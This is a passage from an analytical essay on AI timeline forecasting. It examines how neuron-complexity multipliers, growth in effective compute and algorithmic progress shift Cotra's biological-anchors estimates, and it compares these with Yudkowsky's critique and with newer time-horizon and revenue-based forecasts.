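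| Quantity | Original figure | Multiplier of 11 | Multiplier of 1,100 | Multiplier of 2 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emulation cost, with compartments (FLOP/s) | 1e22 | 1e22 | 1e22 | 1e22 |
| Input-output cost (FLOP/s) | 1e15 | 1.1e16 | 1.1e18 | 2e21 |
| Lifetime compute (FLOP) | 1e24 | 1.1e25 | 1.1e27 | 2e30 |
| Evolution compute (FLOP) | 1e41 | 1e41 to 1.7e41 | 1.7e41 to 7e42 | 1e44 to 1e46 |
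| Short horizon, counted once (FLOP) | 1e31 | 1.1e32 | 1.1e34 | 2e37 |
| Short horizon, counted twice (FLOP) | 1e31 | 1.2e33 | 1.2e37 | 4e43 |
| Medium horizon, counted once (FLOP) | 3e34 | 3e35 | 3e37 | 6e40 |
| Medium horizon, counted twice (FLOP) | 3e34 | 4e36 | 4e40 | 1e47 |

The compute needed for emulation doesn't change, because the compartments already include the dendrites, but an estimate based on simpler neurons would. Zanichelli and colleagues note that if each neuron is more complex than they assume, the computing power and storage needed for an emulation rise in proportion. They also describe a moderately detailed model with five Hodgkin-Huxley compartments per neuron, which they think can probably capture what dendrites compute. At 1.2 million FLOP/s per compartment, each neuron takes 6 million FLOP/s before counting its synapses. That is 600 times Carlsmith's central allowance,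 which is close to the middle multiplier even though it comes from a quite different kind of model.

Evolution compute changes little at first because mammals account for only a small share of the total. The ranges depend on whether the typical mammal is more like a mouse or a rabbit.

The network formula changes most. With a multiplier of 2 million counted twice, even the short-horizon estimate is 4e43 FLOP, or 2e42 with α at exactly 0.8. Both exceed Cotra's estimate of 1e41 FLOP for evolution, although the network anchors assume that modern training methods are much more efficient than natural selection. The medium-horizon estimate reaches 1e41 at a multiplier of about 1,800, and the long-horizon estimate reaches it at about 32.

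If mammal neurons were this complex, evolution compute would also rise, which would put the short-horizon estimate back below it. But the medium-horizon estimate would still exceed the revised evolution total. The network would also have 6e20 parameters, at least 600,000 for every synapse in the human brain. Cotra's original 3e14 parameters seemed reasonable partly because that was close to the number of synapses, and counting a multiplier of 2 million twice removes that support.

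These assumptions are no longer consistent, and the link between F and P is the easiest assumption to drop. Counting the multiplier only once brings the short- and medium-horizon estimates back below 1e41 without assuming that neurons are simple.

Comparing AI models with animals gives another reason to doubt that the larger multipliers apply to AI training. Karnofsky reports that, by Carlsmith's figures, the largest AI models before 2020 were about the size of a honeybee's brain, and GPT-3 was a little smaller than a mouse's. Guille Costa, an intern at Open Philanthropy, found that AI systems seemed able to match the most impressive things honeybees do. If a bee's neurons took 1,100 times as much compute as Carlsmith's method suggests, those systems would have matched the bee with about a thousandth of its brain's computing power. That would mean artificial networks don't need most of what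 neurons compute. This evidence is weak because a bee's abilities are hard to compare with a program's, and bee neurons may be simpler than human ones.

### What the multipliers mean in years

A higher compute requirement delays a forecast by however long it takes developers to make up the difference, which depends on how fast effective compute grows:

extra years = log(increase in training compute) ÷ log(yearly growth)

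For example, a multiplier of 2 million counted once is an increase of 6.3 orders of magnitude. If effective compute grows 10.7 times a year, or by 1.03 orders of magnitude, the delay is about six years. The table uses that rate, which comes from recent data, and 3.6 times a year, which is roughly what Cotra expected:

| Multiplier | Counted once, growth of 3.6 | Counted once, growth of 10.7 | Counted twice, growth of 3.6 | Counted twice, growth of 10.7 |
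|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 2 years | 1 year | 4 years | 2 years |
| 1,100 | 5 years | 3 years | 11 years | 6 years |
| 2 million | 11 years | 6 years | 23 years | 12 years |

Using 0.8 for α shortens the two longest delays to about 20 and 11 years. If the extra computation in neurons doesn't help with the tasks an AI system has to do, there is no delay.

When compute grows rapidly, a multiplier of 1,100 counted once adds three orders of magnitude to the training requirement but only three to five years to the forecast. Horizon length can matter more. The short- and long-horizon medians differ by seven orders of magnitude, which takes about 7 years to cover at the faster growth rate and 13 at the slower one.

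All these figures depend on effective compute growing at the same rate for the whole delay, which is least certain for the longest delays. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the yearly growth factor of 10.7 is the product of a factor of 3.0 from better algorithms and 3.6 from larger training runs. If training runs kept growing by a factor of 3.6 a year, they would be nearly 5 million times as large after 12 years.

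Cotra didn't expect such growth to continue indefinitely. Her model, as Epoch AI describes it, limits spending on a training run to 1% of the largest country's GDP and assumes that computing prices stop falling after six orders of magnitude. After 2025, spending doubles every two years and prices halve every two and a half. If better algorithms also halve the compute requirement every two and a half years, effective compute grows only about 2.5 times a year. A multiplier of 2 million would then add 16 years if counted once and 32 if counted twice, assuming none of the limits were reached.

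They would probably be an obstacle if the multiplier counted twice. Cotra's model assumes that nobody will develop transformative AI this century if the requirement is above the evolution anchor. The 4e43 FLOP in the table therefore moves even the short-horizon estimate beyond 2100, rather than delaying it by 23 or 12 years.

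## Which quantity each kind of forecast needs

Forecasters who start from "the compute of the brain" are often asking different questions, so a discovery about neurons could move one forecast by decades and leave another unchanged. The table matches the most common questions with the quantity each one needs.

| Forecast question | Quantity | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| When could a computer emulate a human brain in real time? | Emulation cost, at a stated level of detail | The program has to calculate what happens inside each cell |
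| How many human-level systems could a given stock of chips run? | Input-output cost | Each copy takes up part of the chips' speed for as long as it runs |
| How much compute would training take if AI learned as efficiently as a person? | Lifetime compute | People are the only known example of that efficiency |
| How much would a brain-sized network need with standard training methods? | Input-output cost, plus the number of parameters and the horizon length | Speed alone doesn't determine how much experience the network needs |
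| How much would it take to find the learner itself by blind search? | Evolution compute | Evolution is the only search known to have found one |
| How much compute would almost certainly be enough? | Evolution compute, plus the environment and an allowance for luck | Any better method would need less |
| When will AI arrive if present trends hold? | None | Forecasters can extend measurements of AI performance directly |

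Input-output cost is most useful for predicting how much work AI could do once human-level systems exist. The estimate of 1.3e27 FLOP for a leading model of 2026 assumes a set of chips that averages about 1.6e20 FLOP/s for three months. If a human-level system needs 1e15 FLOP/s, those chips could run about 160,000 copies at once. A neuron multiplier of 1,100 would reduce that to about 150. The brain estimate is needed only until a human-level system exists, because its developer can then measure how much compute each copy takes.

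An upper bound can be useful even if it is far above the likely answer. Alexander (2022), in *Biological Anchors*, a review of Cotra's report, gives a 2020 price of about $1 for 1e17 FLOP, so evolution's 1e41 FLOP would have cost 1e24 dollars. Yet Karnofsky reports that even if AI needs that much, Cotra's method gives about a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2100, because Cotra projects cheaper computing, better algorithms and larger budgets. Lin doubts that evolution's compute is a safe upper bound. To repeat evolution's search, engineers would need a set of possible designs that includes a generally intelligent one and that they could search efficiently, and nobody knows how to specify such a set.

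### A forecast that used the wrong quantity

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec used his early figure of 1e13 operations per second for the brain and expected supercomputers to reach that speed by about 2010. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* treats this as a prediction of human-level AI in 2010, which did not happen. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) gives Moravec's dates as 2010 for supercomputers and 2030 for personal computers.

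Moravec's figure is a running speed, but the date when someone could build the system depends on its training compute.

To correct the forecast, suppose that a developer is willing to train for one year, and that computers speed up by three orders of magnitude per decade, the rate Yudkowsky's dialogue uses. If AI learns as efficiently as a person, Moravec's figure for the brain gives:

1e13 FLOP/s × 1e9 seconds = 1e22 FLOP

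1e22 FLOP ÷ 3.2e7 seconds in a year ≈ 3e14 FLOP/s

That is about 30 times the speed Moravec expected for 2010. At his rate of progress, reaching it would take another five years, so the corrected date is 2015, which is also wrong.

Cotra's network formula makes a much bigger difference. Moravec's estimate of the brain's speed is a hundredth of the one Cotra used, which lowers her training estimates about 4,000-fold. Her medium-horizon median falls from 3e34 to about 7.5e30 FLOP. Finishing that in a year takes 2.4e23 FLOP/s, more than ten orders of magnitude above 1e13, which moves the date to 2045. The table repeats the calculation with Carlsmith's central figure for the brain:

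| What the forecast uses | Brain at 1e13 FLOP/s | Brain at 1e15 FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the finished system | 2010 | 2017 |
| Lifetime compute | 2015 | 2022 |
| Network formula, short horizon | 2033 | 2045 |
| Network formula, medium horizon | 2045 | 2057 |

A hundredfold error in the brain's speed shifts these dates by 7 to 12 years. Using a running speed where the forecast needs the medium-horizon training total shifts them by 35 to 40 years. Converting the speed into a total over a lifetime is not enough to correct this error, because the dates in the lifetime row have also passed. Most of the delay comes from assuming that a network needs far more experience than a person. None of these dates is a serious forecast, because the calculation leaves out improvements in algorithms and assumes that hardware improves at a constant rate for decades.

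### The argument that no brain quantity helps

Yudkowsky thinks replacing one brain quantity with another repeats Moravec's mistake. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because brains and chips obviously use energy in completely different ways. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, he argues that they use computation just as differently, and that comparing their computation seems more reasonable only because people know less about it.

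In his view, the date depends on how much computing power people have, how much they know about building minds, and how much computing power a mind takes at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph the growth of computing power, but they have no such graph for knowledge and no way to convert a level of knowledge into a hardware requirement. Moravec's study of the retina, however careful, could not supply either of these.

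Yudkowsky also gives reasons to think that an AI could use less computation than a brain. A typical neuron can fire at most about 200 times a second, so a moment of perception can involve only about 100 sequential steps, and the brain makes up for this by doing a huge number of things at once. A modern chip can carry out a billion sequential steps a second. A fast sequential machine can imitate many slow parallel ones, but the reverse is not generally possible, so the brain may need an enormous number of operations for tasks that a chip could do with few. Synapses are also noisy, and it would take more of them than transistors to add two 16-bit numbers exactly.

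These are good reasons to expect that an AI could need less computation than the brain uses. They don't show how much less, and Yudkowsky doesn't claim they do.

Yudkowsky also doubts that a steady rate of improvement, like the halving time of two to three years in Cotra's model, can describe progress in algorithms. According to *Biological Anchors*, he replied that such a rate implies someone using the methods of 2006 could have played professional-level Go with 8 to 16 times AlphaGo's compute. He finds this absurd because researchers in 2006 were only beginning to learn how to train networks with many layers.

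In Alexander's version of the objection, a Victorian scientist wants to predict when people will build spaceships. The scientist notices that the Moon travels through space, guesses that it is 350 kilometres wide (a tenth of its real width), and assumes a spaceship must be that big. The largest ship of 1858 was about 200 metres long. If ships double in length every 18 years, they will reach that size in 2052, which is also Cotra's median date.

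Yudkowsky is suspicious of that date for another reason. The writer Charles Platt observed that people always predict human-level AI about 30 years ahead. Moravec and Kurzweil each predicted it 22 years ahead, and Cotra 32. This may mean forecasters adjust uncertain inputs until the answer seems reasonable. The pattern is weak evidence against any one method, though, because a forecast of "a few decades" made around 2000 will look fairly good if AI arrives in the 2030s.

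### Replies to Yudkowsky

Karnofsky accepts that a forecast based on watts would be silly, but thinks compute is different. In a reply that *Biological Anchors* quotes, he says he would take watts seriously only if AI improved systematically as its power use rose, showed insect-like abilities at about an insect's power level, and began to succeed at tasks such as vision and speech as its power use came within a few orders of magnitude of the human brain's. He thinks all of this is roughly true of compute.

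This reply supports using compute to track progress more than it supports any particular estimate of the compute human-level AI requires. A series of models can improve steadily with compute and still reach human-level ability at far more or far less compute than the estimate for the brain. The comparisons with insects are also loose.

Karnofsky also replies, in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, that the method is useful for bounding timelines, though he agrees with most of the specific criticisms he has heard. Cotra made a similar argument in her report. By the time some company can afford to train a brain-sized network by brute force, somebody will probably have built transformative AI, either that way or by a cheaper method. If so, Yudkowsky's point that AI may need much less computation than the brain doesn't undermine the bound.

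But a method sets an upper bound only if it works. Yudkowsky suspected that a brain-sized version of GPT-3 would stop improving at about the level he expected of GPT-4. Language models have since gone well beyond GPT-4, which counts against his view. However, developers have also changed how they train models, with many now learning to reason at length before they answer, so nobody has tested exactly the design he had in mind.

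Alexander gave Cotra's estimate some weight for two reasons. First, Christiano had compared inventions with their natural counterparts, and the two usually differ in efficiency by a few orders of magnitude, which is a large range but one a forecast can allow for. Second, Carl Shulman had argued that compute drives the discovery of new methods. Researchers with more compute can run more experiments and try methods that would be useless on a small computer.

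Christiano's study of chess programs gives both sides some support. With modern algorithms, a team could have won the 1995 computer chess championship using about one-fiftieth of the winner's compute. Modern hardware would have let it win for far less than a thousandth of the cost. By that measure, hardware improved more than software. But no practical amount of hardware would make the 1995 program play like a program from 2015. Each algorithm seems to have a range in which more compute helps, and better algorithms seem to have wider ranges.

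This also explains why a spaceship's length is an imperfect analogy for compute. No increase in length makes up for not having a rocket, but a developer with unlimited compute could repeat evolution, or play Go by searching every possible game. Better methods are partly ways to do the same thing with less compute. Yudkowsky's argument is therefore strong against a forecast that treats the brain's compute as the amount AI will need. It is weaker against one that spreads its estimate over many orders of magnitude, as Cotra's did.

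### The inputs that mattered more

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* describes a different criticism from the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, who thought that Cotra's elaborate model mostly restated an assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper. If it does, developers will eventually have enough compute even to repeat evolution. Nostalgebraist added in passing that the forecast relied on an estimate of algorithmic progress, which Cotra said she had spent less time on than any other main part of the model.

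In 2025, John Crox compared the assumptions of Cotra and Davidson with data from Epoch AI. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow about 3.6 times a year, but it grew about 10.7 times a year. They were fairly close on spending and chip prices, though they ignored the trend towards longer training runs. Their biggest error was about algorithms, which they expected to become 30% more efficient each year, while the measured improvement was 200%. On a logarithmic scale, that error accounts for about three-quarters of the gap between expected and actual growth.

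Cotra's main source on algorithms was a study of image classifiers by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They found that by 2019 researchers could match AlexNet, a well-known classifier from 2012, with 44 times less training compute, which means the compute needed had halved every 16 months. Cotra expected slower progress on transformative AI, because researchers can't directly measure their progress towards it, and chose a halving time of two to three years. Using 16 months would have helped, but not enough, because it amounts to an improvement of about 70% a year, while a threefold yearly improvement means halving every seven or eight months. Alexander explains that matching AlexNet was an easy task, for which researchers had already found most of the savings. Later research found that algorithmic progress can appear ten times faster or slower depending on whether the task is easy or hard.

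Cotra also entered some of these inputs as single values. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, warned that this made the model overconfident. The model assigned less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now consider most likely.

In 2022, Alexander tested some of these inputs to *Biological Anchors*. He changed the weights on the anchors, cut the share of GDP that developers would spend, and assumed faster algorithmic progress and a slower fall in hardware prices. The median moved only from 2052 to about 2065, but his changes to algorithms and hardware partly cancelled out, so the small shift doesn't show that the forecast is robust.

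### What the correction shows about brain estimates

Davidson's version of the model adds the effect of AI systems that speed up AI research. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that when Crox put the measured growth into this version, the date moved to about 2030. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson estimates that training an AI able to do all cognitive tasks takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as training one that can readily do 20% of them.

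Crox in fact made two changes. One raised the growth of effective compute, from about 2.5 times a year in the version of the model he used to about 12. The other lowered the amount of compute that full automation requires:

| Change to Davidson's model | Date of full economic automation |
|---|---|
| None | About 2040 |
| Faster growth only | Late 2034 |
| Lower requirement only | 2032 |
| Both | Late 2028 |

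Crox's overall estimate of about 2030 also accounts for more cautious and more aggressive versions. Faster growth alone moves the date by five or six years, and the lower requirement alone by about eight.

Davidson's original requirement was 1e36 FLOP with the algorithms of 2022, based on Cotra's comparisons with biology. Crox replaced it with an estimate based on existing AI. He guessed that the best systems of 2024 had about 1e27 FLOP of effective compute and could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, though he considered anything from 1% to 10% reasonable. Using Davidson's estimate of how automation rises with compute, he calculated that full automation would take about 2e32 FLOP, 5,000 times less than Davidson's original figure.

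So correcting the growth estimate while keeping the biological requirement unchanged doesn't give a date of about 2030. Alexander concludes that most of Cotra's model held up. That is fair for her general approach, in which progress follows effective compute, but less secure for her estimate of how much compute AI needs.

A rough calculation shows how an error in the growth rate compares with an error in the compute requirement. GPT-3 took about 1e23 FLOP to train, and Cotra's medium-horizon median is 3e34, a gap of about 11.5 orders of magnitude. If effective compute grew by a constant factor of 3.6 a year, it would close that gap in 21 years, and at 10.7 a year it would take 11. (Cotra's own date was later partly because she expected growth to slow.) At the slower rate, the requirement would have to fall by more than five orders of magnitude to shorten the wait by the same ten years.

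An error in the brain's FLOP/s could matter as much as the growth rate did, but the size needed depends on how the forecast uses the figure. An error of a little under 1,000 times is enough if the figure counts twice, as in Cotra's formula, but the error has to be nearly 200,000 times if the figure counts only once. The growth rate therefore mattered about as much as a large neuron multiplier counted twice, and much more than the same multiplier counted once.

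Nobody has yet tested Cotra's compute requirements against a transformative model. Alexander notes that a date of about 2030 matches what people now expect, but this only shows that forecasts agree with each other. The date could also be right even if the compute requirement and the growth rate are both too high, because the two errors could cancel out.

Even the arrival of such a model might not show which of Cotra's anchors is right, because the comparison depends on how much algorithms have improved, which is much harder to measure than the number of chips. If a developer trains the model in 2030 with 1e29 FLOP, a forecaster would have to estimate how much compute the same result would have taken with 2020 algorithms. If algorithmic efficiency tripled every year, the answer is about 6e33 FLOP, close to the medium-horizon estimate. If it improved by 30% a year, the answer is about 1.4e30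 FLOP, below even the short-horizon estimate.

Alexander's review also considers whether Yudkowsky was right to expect a new approach to AI. Alexander sees one important break in the trend since 2020, which came around 2024 when developers began letting models use much more compute while answering. He doesn't think the change was big enough to count as a new approach, but other commentators do, because Cotra's model tracked training compute and this improvement came largely from elsewhere. Yudkowsky was right that AI would probably come before 2050, at least by current expectations. But much of the error in Cotra's forecast came from the growth rate, and Yudkowsky did not predict that in his argument against biological comparisons.

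### How newer forecasts work

Many recent forecasts start from what AI systems can already do. METR, an independent evaluator, measures how long skilled people take to complete software tasks, and then finds the length of task that each AI model can complete with a given success rate. This length is the model's time horizon, which is different from Cotra's horizon length. The simplest forecast extends the trend in time horizons until it reaches tasks as long as a real project.

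AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, builds on this in its model of December 2025. It uses METR's trend to estimate how much effective compute it would take to automate all the coding at a leading AI company. The model then adjusts the trend in three ways:

- The growth of compute and of research staff may slow as companies run into limits on chips, energy and money.
- AI systems may speed up the research that improves them.
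- Each doubling of the time horizon may be easier than the one before, because a system that can do any task at all would have no longest task.

The model estimates how quickly AI could go from automating coding to automating what the model's developers call research taste, the ability to choose promising experiments and learn from them. It then simulates how much faster research would go without people.

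Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, got a median of late 2030 from the model. He moved it to mid-2032 to allow for mistakes in the model and shortages of training data, with a 10th percentile of 2027 and a 90th of 2085. With his colleague Daniel Kokotajlo's settings, replacing the accelerating trend with a steady exponential one delays automated coding by five years, to 2034. If the time horizon keeps doubling about every four months, as it did more recently, automated coding arrives in 2030 even with the steady trend.

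Changes to the model itself have had effects of a similar size. With median settings, the group's earlier model predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027, and the new one predicts it in December 2031. About two of those five years come from a lower estimate of how much AI systems will speed up research before they can do all the coding. The earlier estimate was higher partly because of a bug.

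These forecasts require an estimate of how long a time horizon human-level AI needs, instead of how much compute it needs. Kokotajlo is unsure whether an 80% success rate on month-long tasks would be enough to automate coding, or whether the tasks would need to be closer to 100 years long. Time horizons are also becoming harder to measure, because longer tasks cost much more to design and to test on people. Kokotajlo worries that METR will have more or less given up on measuring time horizons by 2027.

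Another method ignores AI's abilities and extrapolates revenue. At the end of 2025, leading AI companies were together earning about $20 billion a year, and this was growing about fourfold annually. At that rate, their revenue would reach $100 trillion a year, most of the world economy, around the end of 2031. AI Futures Project gives this method some weight, but no earlier industry has sustained such growth for nearly that long.

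Some forecasts still use brain quantities. GATE, a model from Epoch AI that predicts human-level AI in 2034 with its median settings, takes its training requirement from Cotra's method. Crox dropped that requirement but kept Davidson's estimate of how much more compute full automation takes than partial automation. That estimate rests partly on how animals' behaviour changes with brain size. AI Futures Project doesn't use an estimate of the brain's compute to predict when coding will be automated, because it considers benchmark trends better evidence, but it still credits the older method with a surprisingly good record. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, used that method around 2001 to give a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028, and has kept to that date since.

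If neuroscientists showed that a cortical neuron takes 1,100 times as much compute as Carlsmith assumed, a forecast based on time horizons would stay the same, because the finding would not change how quickly AI systems are improving at software tasks. Anyone using GATE would have to decide whether to multiply its training requirement by 1,100 once, twice or not at all.
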